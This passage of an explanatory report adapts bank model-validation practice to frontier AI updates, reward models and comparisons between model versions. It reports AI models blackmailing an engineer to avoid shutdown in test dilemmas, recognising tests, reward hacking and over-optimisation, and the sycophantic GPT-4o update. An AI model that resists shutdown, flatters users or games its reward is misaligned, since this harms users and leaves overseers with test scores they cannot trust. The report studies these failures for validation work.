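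Extreme inputs can reveal a different kind of fault. Suppose the database records zero card use for someone who has never had a card. If they have also missed no payments, the formula gives them a default probability of 1.8%, the lowest it can produce, although the bank knows almost nothing about them. When a test finds a problem like this, managers can change the model, rely on it less, limit its use, or develop a new approach under the guidance.

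### UBS's mortgage securities

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, mostly on securities backed by US mortgages. In April 2008 it published a report to shareholders on the causes. Its supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, confirmed the findings that September in *Subprime Crisis* (2008).

The largest source of loss was the top layer of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools securities backed by mortgages and other loans and divides the income into layers. Losses fall on the bottom layer first, so the top layer loses money only after the layers below it are gone. Rating agencies gave these top layers their highest grade, AAA. UBS held about $50 billion of them and wrote off about $21.7 billion.

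The safety of the top layer depends heavily on whether borrowers default together. In an invented example, a pool contains 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top layer loses money only if more than 15 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 27,000. Now suppose house prices slump in one year out of ten, and 23% of borrowers default in a slump but only 3% in other years. The average default rate is still 5%, but the chance of a loss rises to nearly 1 in 10. A sensitivity analysis of this one assumption would have shown that the top layer was much riskier than it looked.

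The shareholder report found that UBS had based its VaR and stress tests on five years of "relatively positive growth", according to the Risk.net article *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. Those data gave little reason to worry about a slump. In the example above, if slumps come at random, a five-year history will contain none about 59% of the time. A bank with such a history would estimate a default rate of 3% and see no sign that defaults cluster.

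UBS also relied on the ratings in place of its own analysis. Jorion (2009) explained in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* that the bank treated AAA layers of these securities as if they were ordinary AAA corporate bonds. Unlike an ordinary bond, the top layer could quickly become exposed if a slump wiped out the layers below it. The rating agencies had made the same kind of mistake by calibrating their models to a period of rising house prices, so they underestimated how often borrowers would default together.

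These errors affected every later check. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the positions barely registered in VaR, so they did not appear in key risk reports. UBS hedged only 2–4% of many of these positions, a decision the magazine CFO attributed to the same confidence in AAA ratings. The bank had considered harsher assumptions for its risk models but discarded them as unrealistic. Internal auditors had told a risk committee that the lower layers could erode suddenly, and investigators found no evidence that anyone followed this up. Back-testing eventually exposed the VaR model's flaws. Losses exceeded its limit 29 times in 2007, when Jorion would have expected two or three, but by then the bank already held the securities.

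A better design review might not have saved UBS, since its supervisor also blamed ambitious growth targets, cheap internal funding and the lack of limits on the size of these positions. The supervisor noted that virtually every other firm in the market had misjudged the same risks. This shared error exposes a weakness in the 2011 guidance, under which validators check that modelling judgements are consistent with sound industry practice. UBS could probably have passed that check. An AI validator who only checks whether a developer's methods match those of its competitors could miss a fault that they all share.

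### Applying these steps to a frontier model

A bank can explain why missed payments predict default, but no comparable theory connects a frontier model's weights to its behaviour. Training sets the weights automatically, so the developers have no reasons for individual weights that a validator could dispute. They can, however, give reasons for their choice of training data, rewards and training order. Reviewing the design of an update is therefore more practical than reviewing the design of the whole model.

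A frontier model has no single intended use, but an update usually has a fairly specific aim, such as stopping the model from falsely reporting that it has finished programming tasks. The validator can judge the new data and rewards against that aim, then check for side effects on the model's other main uses.

The bank validator's question that carries over best to frontier models is whether the data represent the intended use, and an Anthropic case shows its value. In a test built on fictional ethical dilemmas, models from the Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced this mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of the safety data were ordinary chat without tool use, although people were starting to use the models as agents. A validator could have noticed this mismatch from the training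 records alone. But people might not have acted on the warning, because chat data had been good enough for earlier models.

In a later experiment, the team added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts to its chat-based safety training. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the dilemmas improved slightly faster than with plain chat. Validators should therefore compare the training data with real use in format as well as topic.

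Sensitivity analysis is harder to apply to a language model than to a credit score. If the credit score accepts 0 to 20 missed payments and card use in whole percentages from 0 to 100, it has 2,121 possible inputs, and a validator can check them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word requests. A sentence also has no natural "small change", because deleting one word can reverse its meaning. A validator can instead change details that should not matter. When Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name in one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often if the name was not Claude. This suggests that some of the safety training depended on the name, which would concern any business that gives the model a different one.

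Tests with extreme inputs, such as the dilemmas, can also be used on frontier models, but they show less about a frontier model's limits than they would about the credit score's. The score always rises with card use, so if it works at 50% and 90%, it is unlikely to behave strangely at 70%. A language model that has handled two requests well may still mishandle one that lies somewhere between them.

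### Interpretability as evidence

A frontier developer could still borrow the Federal Reserve's 2026 idea of using interpretability measures, or comparison with other models, where theory offers little help. But interpretability researchers cannot yet explain a frontier model the way a validator can explain a credit score.

Some interpretability researchers have turned to more practical goals. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, described his team's move towards testable tasks that bear on safety problems in today's models. One influence on him was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

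Validators should use interpretability tools as supporting evidence. If the tools suggest that a model recognised it was being tested, validators have good reason to distrust the safety score and design a more realistic test. Finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that the model is safe, because nobody knows how much the tools miss. The model's own explanation of an answer is even weaker evidence, since it is another output and may not describe the process that produced the answer.

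Comparison with other models does not depend on understanding any of them, although models trained on similar data can share the same errors.

### When better test scores mislead

The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues are probably the most useful published example of how a developer's evidence can mislead a reviewer. The researchers further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it then took a harmful action in three kinds of fictional dilemma: blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime.

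| Additional training data | Size (tokens) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI does not misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

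The first set of examples had surprisingly little effect, although each showed an AI behaving well in a situation much like the test. Examples that also gave good reasons for the behavior worked far better. In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. These conversations were quite unlike the test, but they matched the result of a set about 28 times as large.

The separate audits, which were automated checks for a wider range of misbehaviour, are more important for a reviewer. Training on cases like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment in the audits, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall audit result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included test-like dilemmas, followed the same pattern. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often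 than Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

Banks usually guard against this problem by testing a model on data held back from development. That probably would not have been enough here. If the developers had held back a random sample of the test-like dilemmas, the model would have done well on those too, because they closely resembled the ones it was trained on. A reviewer should ask for at least one test that differs in kind from the training data.

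The developer should also not use the test to choose the training method. Suppose a developer tries ten datasets that all leave the true failure rate at 5%, and tests each resulting model on 200 cases. On average, the best of the ten will fail about 3% of them through luck alone. Luck could easily explain the smaller improvements that developers claim for most updates, though not a fall from 22% to 1%.

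Other methods also carried over to unfamiliar situations. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But Kutasov and colleagues could not rule out harmful behaviour in situations that their tests did not cover. A reviewer should therefore require evidence of broad improvement for each update.

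### The limits of screening training data

A developer might also give a reviewer evidence that it has screened its training data for harmful material. This evidence is useful because screening can remove obvious problems, but data that passes can still make a model misaligned.

Screening is also a poor predictor of whether training data will improve a model's behaviour. The examples that only reduced harmful actions from 22% to 15% had all passed a check for good behaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues selected examples by reward model scores instead, the results were even worse. To find out how the data affected the model, a reviewer has to test the model after training.

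### What a reviewer can still demand

Without needing a theory of neural networks, a reviewer can begin by asking for a record of everything that changed in the data and training since the last validated version. The record has to cover earlier training stages as well as the latest one. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about different specifications of how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values, but a reviewer who saw only the final stage would have found no difference in their training.

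The developer should also give a reason for each change, and separate the evidence that a fix works from the evidence about what caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues inferred that gaps in safety training had caused the blackmail partly because better safety data reduced it. That result is suggestive, but a fix can work without addressing the original cause. They also observed that alignment improved during reinforcement learning, which is better evidence that this later training did not cause the blackmail.

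Before training, the developer should write down the results it expects. For example, it might predict that false claims of finished work will fall from 8% to below 4%, and that refusals of harmless requests will rise by no more than half a percentage point. If false claims fall only to 7%, the new model is still better, but the developer's explanation of the problem is probably wrong or incomplete. A written prediction also makes it harder to discard an inconvenient result as unrealistic, as UBS did with its harsher assumptions.

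Finally, a reviewer can ask for ablations, experiments that remove one change at a time. To produce the advice data, Claude improved the users' questions and later rewrote the answers to fit the constitution. The rate of harmful actions was 2% when the questions were not improved, which was within the margin of error, and 19% when the answers were not rewritten. A reviewer could not have learned from the final score alone that rewriting the answers was the step that mattered.

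Removing one change at a time can mislead if two changes fix the same fault, because removing either one alone leaves the fault fixed. A reviewer who suspects this should ask the developer to remove both together. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since an update with five changes would need 32 training runs. Removing them one at a time needs seven, counting the full update and the old version.

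Even seven full runs would be too expensive for most frontier updates, so developers will have to do much of this work on smaller models or with shorter training. Reviewers should treat the results as provisional until the predicted effects appear in the full-sized model. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and had no systematic evidence of how their methods scale. The 2011 guidance also warns against relying solely on a model's developer for evidence, so the reviewer should choose at least one ablation and repeat it independently.

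## Validating the reward model

A validator who reviews an update's design must rely heavily on evidence from the developer. The reward model is an exception, because the validator can compare its scores directly with people's judgements before the developer uses it to train anything.

### From comparisons to a score

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add an output that produces a single number. They then fit its scores to people's choices between pairs of answers, or sometimes to another model's choices.

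The logistic formula given earlier for this step is called the Bradley–Terry model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the usual training error for one comparison:

error = log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 0.5 and the rejected answer 1.0. It then assigns a 38% probability to the choice the person made, and the error is 0.97. If training moves the scores to 0.9 and 0.6, the probability rises to 57% and the error falls to 0.55.

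A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions. A validator therefore can't set a pass mark such as "an average score above 3", and can't interpret a higher average from a new reward model until the developer has put the old and new scores on a common scale.

The developer then trains the main model, which researchers call the policy, to produce answers that score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective:

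maximise: average score − β × KL

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, often the policy before reinforcement learning. A larger β increases the penalty for moving away.

For example, suppose the reference model gives a long answer 10% of the time and a short one 90% of the time, and the reward model scores the long answer 2 and the short one 0. The best policy under this objective multiplies each probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, it gives the long answer 45% of the time. This rises to 86% with β = 0.5 and 99.7% with β = 0.25. If people find the two answers equally good, the developer has made a rare kind of answer the usual one because of a scoring error.

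### Why it needs its own validation

The reward model should have its own inventory entry and its own validation because, like a bank model, it outputs a number that people can test. Although users never see it, a developer may use one reward model to train several policies, filter training data and choose between finished answers, so a single fault could reach many products. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) similarly argues that a firm should review a trading agent's reward function as rigorously as any other risk policy.

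They also object that SR 11-7 assumes a model behaves consistently between reviews. This is less of a problem for a reward model whose weights stay fixed during a training run, but its own scores change the answers it has to score.

Besides the version and the preference data, the inventory entry should record who made the comparisons and under what instructions, which model wrote the answers, how much weight the score gets relative to other reward signals, and which policies the developer may train with it. Approval for one policy should not carry over to another, because when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, results dropped sharply if the reward model came from a different model lineage than the policy, even if it had a high benchmark score.

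In one respect, a reward model is easier to check than a credit score, because a validator can ask someone to compare two answers today, while a bank waits a year to learn whether a borrower has defaulted. However, this comparison only tests whether the reward model predicts people's choices. If people tend to choose confident answers that are wrong, a reward model could pass the test perfectly and still train the policy to give such answers. Some of the test answers should therefore come with a verified solution or an expert's judgement.

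### Agreement with people and benchmark scores

The basic test measures how often the reward model agrees with people on comparisons held back from training. If it agrees on 75% of them, the validator needs to know how often people agree with each other, since 75% may be close to the best possible result. The validator should also check the reward model's probabilities. Among 1,000 pairs where it gives one answer a 70% chance of winning, people should choose that answer about 700 times. If they choose it only 600 times, the reward model is exaggerating small differences, and training will exaggerate them further.

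Public benchmarks let a developer compare its reward model with others. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 requests in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best reward model in the published results averaged 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on following precise instructions. For an update meant to improve that skill, the 66.3% is more relevant than the average.

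The benchmark predicts how well reward models perform in some uses much better than in others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to various test questions, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen answers. The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Very low scores were a warning sign, but reward models scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies, as long as they suited the policy being trained.

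*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. They had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks but differed in how often they gave unsound reasons for a correct choice.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
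| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

In the researchers' example of an unsound reason, a reward model correctly picks the kinder reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but cites the reply's bullet points as the reason. They then trained the same small policy with each reward model. The scores rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

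This is good evidence that benchmark accuracy is not enough to approve a reward model. It is weaker evidence that unsound reasons caused the collapse, because the two reward models differ in other ways, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly reports that a reward model with a higher benchmark score did not always produce a better policy. It also reports that answers kept getting longer when the policy was trained with a reward model of 7 billion weights, while their length was much more stable with one of 72 billion.

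A reward model's accuracy score counts every wrong ranking equally, although some do little harm in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes measures that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, but their correlation with it could still be weak.

### Sensitivity to length, doubt and flattery

Sensitivity analysis suits reward models fairly well, because a validator can change one property of an answer without changing its content. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. For school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer with a correct one of about 170 words, and then with a padded version of the correct one averaging 477 words. Padding should not change which answer is right.

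Answer length affected the scores of all five reward models. An older model favoured the padded answers, as earlier research would suggest. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, had the opposite fault and more often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A validator who only checked for a preference for longer answers would have missed this.

Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers also lowered the reward models' accuracy, by 22.6% on average. All five models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated without doubt. Training on such scores would discourage a policy from expressing uncertainty when it should.

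Flattery is harder to test because people like it too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured agreeable answers about as often as people did. General language models used as judges favoured them about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human comparisons with a language model's to save money could therefore make a policy more flattering.

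Validators of credit scores often check that each variable has the expected sign, for example that more missed payments raise the predicted risk. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) shows that the same check can work for a reward model that adds up weighted scores for named qualities. The reward model's training comparisons came from a language model following Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages flattery, yet the fitted weight on flattery was positive. The developer of such a reward model can see this error and fix the sign. Most reward models produce a single score with no visible weights, so a validator has to find the same error by testing.

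Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) finds that length is most likely to be associated with flattery and expressed confidence, so a policy that is no longer rewarded for long answers may flatter more or express more confidence instead. After any correction, the validator should repeat all the tests.

### A default model that failed when lenders changed

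All these tests use answers written before the policy starts to optimise against the score. US mortgage lending is a well-documented example of what can happen afterwards. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied subprime mortgages that lenders issued between 1997 and 2006 and sold to investors.

Investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, but not what a loan officer might learn in an interview, such as that the borrower's job was at risk. A lender that kept its loans had good reason to find this out, but one that planned to sell them had much less, because investors would pay the same price either way. As sales to investors grew, borrowers who looked the same to investors became riskier.

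In 1997, the credit score and relative loan size explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates, and by 2006 they explained almost 50%. Lenders were increasingly setting rates by the variables that investors could see.

The economists estimated a default model on loans from 1997–2000, when lenders sold about 35% of subprime loans, and applied it to loans from 2001–2006, when they sold about 70%. The model predicted that about 6% of loans issued in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9% did. The errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and, from 2003, for those with few documents. A loan officer's knowledge would have been most useful for these borrowers.

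Falling house prices also raised defaults among the later loans. The economists therefore re-estimated the model each year, then added as an input the actual change in house prices over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known at the time.

| Default model | Shortfall in predicted defaults, 2005 loans | Shortfall, 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated once, on 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 points | 25.5 points |
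| Re-estimated each year | 8.3 points | 15.1 points |
| Re-estimated each year, with later house prices | 4.9 points | 6.1 points |

In a further test, the economists estimated the model on the earliest loans with few documents and used it to predict defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000. The average error was close to zero, so a validator who tested the model on those later loans would probably have approved it just before it began to fail.

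The journal version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), adds that interest rates became worse predictors of default as sales to investors increased. But this explanation cannot be the only one. *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020), which covers mortgages issued from 2004 to 2016, finds that default models, including machine-learning ones, also failed after 2008, when this kind of sale had almost disappeared. It attributes the failures to changes over time in how borrowers' characteristics relate to the events that trigger default. The pattern of errors still suggests that lenders' behaviour made the failures worse in the boom.

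A policy in training is in a similar position to those lenders. Its reward depends on what the reward model can measure, which may include length, tone and confidence but not whether legal advice is right. Lenders took years to adjust, but reinforcement learning searches for high scores directly and can change a policy within a single training run, so a reward model could become unreliable much sooner than a loan-default model.

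### How far a policy can be pushed

Researchers call it over-optimisation when a reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and trained smaller ones on its choices. As they optimised against a smaller model, the large model's score first rose and then fell.

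For best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, the true gain followed a simple formula:

true gain = d × (a − b × d), where d = √KL

With invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. It falls to zero at d = 5, and beyond that the answers are worse than with no optimisation. The formula, chosen using up to 1,000 answers per request, then predicted results for up to 60,000.

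More comparisons make a reward model safer to optimise against, but the improvement is slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. Doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises log M only from 12.6 to 13.3. This is a guide to how the limit should grow, and does not give its exact value for a real product. The experiments also used a large reward model in place of people, and selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

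A limit on optimisation protects against some faults in a reward model better than others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) includes a small worked example in which a flawed score overrates bad answers that are rare at first. As optimisation continues, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then drops to 0.40, so stopping early would help a great deal. If the flawed score overrates a bad answer that is already common, the true reward falls from the start. Flattery may often be a fault of this second kind, since chatbots already flatter people.

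The highest-scoring answers need the closest checks, because optimisation makes them more common. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) describes a simulated score that is accurate except among the best answers, whose order it reverses. Results look acceptable while the policy stays near its starting point, but collapse as it moves away. Such a fault would barely change the result of a held-out test if it affected only a few answers in a hundred.

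### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Together they are probably the best public record of a reward signal going wrong in a major product. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published three days later, gave much more detail.

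The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user ratings had probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

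Adding user ratings to the reward can make training encourage flattery even when the main signal correctly penalizes it. Suppose a flattering answer scores −1 on the main signal and +3 on user ratings, and an honest answer scores 0 on both. Training on the main signal alone discourages flattery. If the developer weights the main signal at 0.7 and user ratings at 0.3, the flattering answer scores +0.2 while the honest answer still scores 0, so training encourages flattery. Validating each signal separately would not reveal this, so the validator has to test the combined score with the weights that training will use.

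Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked fine. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but none of its release tests measured flattery.

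The company therefore had to choose between good numbers and the testers' unease. It chose the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

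The favourable A/B test deserves more suspicion than OpenAI gave it in its account. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both as one of the measures in such tests and as part of the new reward signal. A policy trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. A bank validator would object to this, just as they would object to testing a credit score on the loans used to build it.

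OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI had already said in its first account that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That change is sensible but may be slow to check, because the developer has to wait to learn whether people are still satisfied.

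### The goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a stranger and much less harmful case, in which the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and the habit grew in later models.

The first clue was that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

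OpenAI had used this signal only when training the Nerdy personality, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. The company also found many such mentions in the training data for GPT-5.5, which suggests that earlier models' answers had carried the habit into later training. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product to suppress mentions of goblins.

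OpenAI made this comparison afterwards, but a validator could make it before training by using the reward model to score pairs of answers that differ in one word or habit. It is hard to know which habits to test, though, and nobody would have thought to test for goblins. A developer could instead track which words and phrases become more common during a training run, then check whether the reward model favours them. It should also record which models' answers go into later training data. Otherwise, it could remove a faulty reward signal and still pass on the habits it produced to later models.

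*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, reports that over-optimisation also appears in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem just by removing the reward model that a validator would test.

### A procedure for each update

Before training, the validator should test the exact combination of reward signals the developer plans to use, on recent answers from the policy those signals will train. The tests should measure how well the scores agree with people's judgements, and how the scores change when an answer's length, expressed doubt or flattery changes. The validator should also search for bad answers that score highly. To do this, the validator can have the policy write several thousand answers to each of a few hundred requests, and ask people to read only the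 few highest-scoring answers to each. This costs far less than a training run and shows roughly what kind of answers optimisation would produce.

The developer should then set a limit on how far the policy may move and write it down before training. A KL penalty is the usual tool, but a limited one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty score but doesn't fix the score, and notes that some reasoning models have recently been trained successfully without it. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling to achieve a similar result, so a limit set for one method can't be reused for another.

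During training, a second reward model can act as a challenger. The developer should train it on different comparisons, preferably made by different people, and never use its scores to train the language model. If the first reward model's score keeps rising after the second's has started to fall, the developer should pause training and have people read the latest answers. Agreement between the two is less informative because they may share a bias. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were biased against expressions of doubt.

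After training, the validator should check again how often the reward model agrees with people, this time on the new policy's own answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses "generalisation gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on the optimised policy's answers. Suppose the reward model agreed with people on 75% of the original pairs but only 62% of the new ones. With 1,000 new comparisons, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so chance would not explain the fall. The developer should then stop using that reward model for further training and examine what the policy learned from it.

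The usual remedy is to collect comparisons of the new answers and retrain the reward model. This should help, but in the mortgage study, re-estimating the default model every year removed only about 40% of its error, because lenders' behaviour and the housing market kept changing. The policy will likewise change again as soon as training resumes, so the developer needs to repeat the check after each round.

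## Comparing the new version with the old one and with challenger models

After training, the validator can run the complete new version beside other models. A model is hard to judge on its own because nobody can specify how a chatbot should answer every request, but people can often tell whether the new version answers worse than the one it would replace.

### Three comparisons that banks make

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested that a bank can use benchmarking to compare its credit score with a credit bureau's, or to check a quick method of pricing a security against a more accurate one that takes too long to run every day.

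Credit scorers often test a candidate score, the challenger, against the one currently used to make decisions, the champion. In the cheaper form of this test, the bank scores every applicant with the challenger but doesn't use the results to make decisions. Suppose 10,000 people apply. The bank accepts 6,000 using the champion. It would also have accepted 6,000 using the challenger, including 5,000 of the same people. A year later, the bank knows which of the 6,000 it accepted have defaulted, but not whether the 1,000 it would have accepted only under the challenger would have done so. To find out, it has to use the challenger to make decisions for a random share of applicants, perhaps 5%, and bear the losses if the challenger is worse.

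Under the 2011 guidance, an adjusted model should normally outperform the original in parallel outcomes analysis before replacing it. But "outperform" needs a definition, because the OCC distinguishes discriminatory power, which is how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, from predictive power, which is how accurate its predictions are. An adjusted score might rank borrowers better than the original but predict 2% defaults in a group where 4% default. The adjusted score would help the bank choose whom to accept, but the bank would lose money if it used the score to set interest rates.

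A frontier update can easily improve programming and worsen medical advice, so the developer should specify in its written predictions, before training, which behaviours must improve and which need only hold steady. Some updates, such as a cheaper way of serving the model, are not meant to improve behaviour. A fairer standard for these is that the new version must not be worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed beforehand.

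### Four ways to compare a frontier update

| Comparison | Closest bank practice | What it can detect | Main costs and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts to both versions | Parallel outcomes analysis | Changes on chosen tasks, including dangerous ones | Grading; misses uses that no prompt covers |
| Silent running on copied traffic | Challenger that scores but does not decide | Changes on real requests, crashes, slow answers | Extra computing; privacy; no user reactions |
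| Staged release to a random share of users | Challenger that decides for some applicants | Changes in what users do, such as giving up on a task | Exposes users to faults; slow to reveal rare ones |
| Rival or older model as reference | Benchmarking | Faults that the old and new versions share | The reference may have the same fault |

Only the first comparison suits dangerous requests, because the developer can run it before any user sees the new version and can include as many such requests as it likes. But it is only partly a parallel outcomes analysis, because while a program can check whether code works, the "outcome" for most other answers is a grader's opinion.

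Silent running sends a copy of each real request to the new version and hides its answers from users. It works well for single questions. In a longer conversation, the user's second message responds to the old version's first answer, so the new version is soon continuing a conversation that its own answers would not have led to. Agents are even harder to test this way. If both versions can send email, the recipient gets two messages, so the developer has to give the silent version simulated tools, which may not behave like the real ones.

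A staged release avoids these problems but takes time. If a product answers a million requests a day and 1% of them go to the new version, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests will appear about once every ten days, which is over a third of the life of a four-week version. User reactions can also mislead, as they did when OpenAI's trials favoured the flattering GPT-4o update.

These three comparisons can miss errors when they involve only the old and new versions, which usually share much of their training. If both versions give the same wrong advice about a medicine, the comparison will show no difference. Comparing the new version with a rival's model may reveal the error, as may comparing it with a much older version if later training introduced the error.

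### Pairing the results

Sending the same prompts to both versions has a statistical advantage as well. Suppose a validator runs 5,000 prompts on each, with these results:

| | Old version passes | Old version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **New version passes** | 4,855 | 15 |
| **New version fails** | 30 | 100 |

The failure rate has risen from 2.3% to 2.6%. Both versions were tested on the same 5,000 prompts, and only the 45 on which their results differed are evidence of which version is better. If the validator ignored this pairing and treated the results as two unrelated samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about a third of the time.

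If the versions were equally reliable, each of those 45 prompts would be like a coin toss, as likely to go against the old version as the new one. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

(30 − 15)² / (30 + 15) = 225 / 45 = 5.0

A value of 5.0 or more has a probability of about 0.025 if the versions are equally reliable. An exact calculation with 45 coin tosses gives 0.036, so by either method the new version is probably worse.

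The validator also needs to know how much worse the new version is. The measured rise is 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.56. If the developer had promised a rise of no more than 0.5 points, this test would not confirm that it had kept the promise. A small test can't confirm it either. With 500 prompts and a split of 3 to 2, the validator would find no significant difference, but would have had little chance of finding one.

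The test treats the prompts as independent. If the 5,000 prompts are 500 questions with ten wordings each, the evidence is weaker than it looks.

Each result is also a single random draw, because the same version may pass a prompt today and fail it tomorrow. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, recommend running a prompt many times, each in a fresh session, and comparing the whole distribution of responses. One of their measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose the old version answers a question about a loan with "approve" 70% of the time, "refer to a colleague" 20% and "decline" 10%, while the new one gives 55%, 25% and 20%. The distance is

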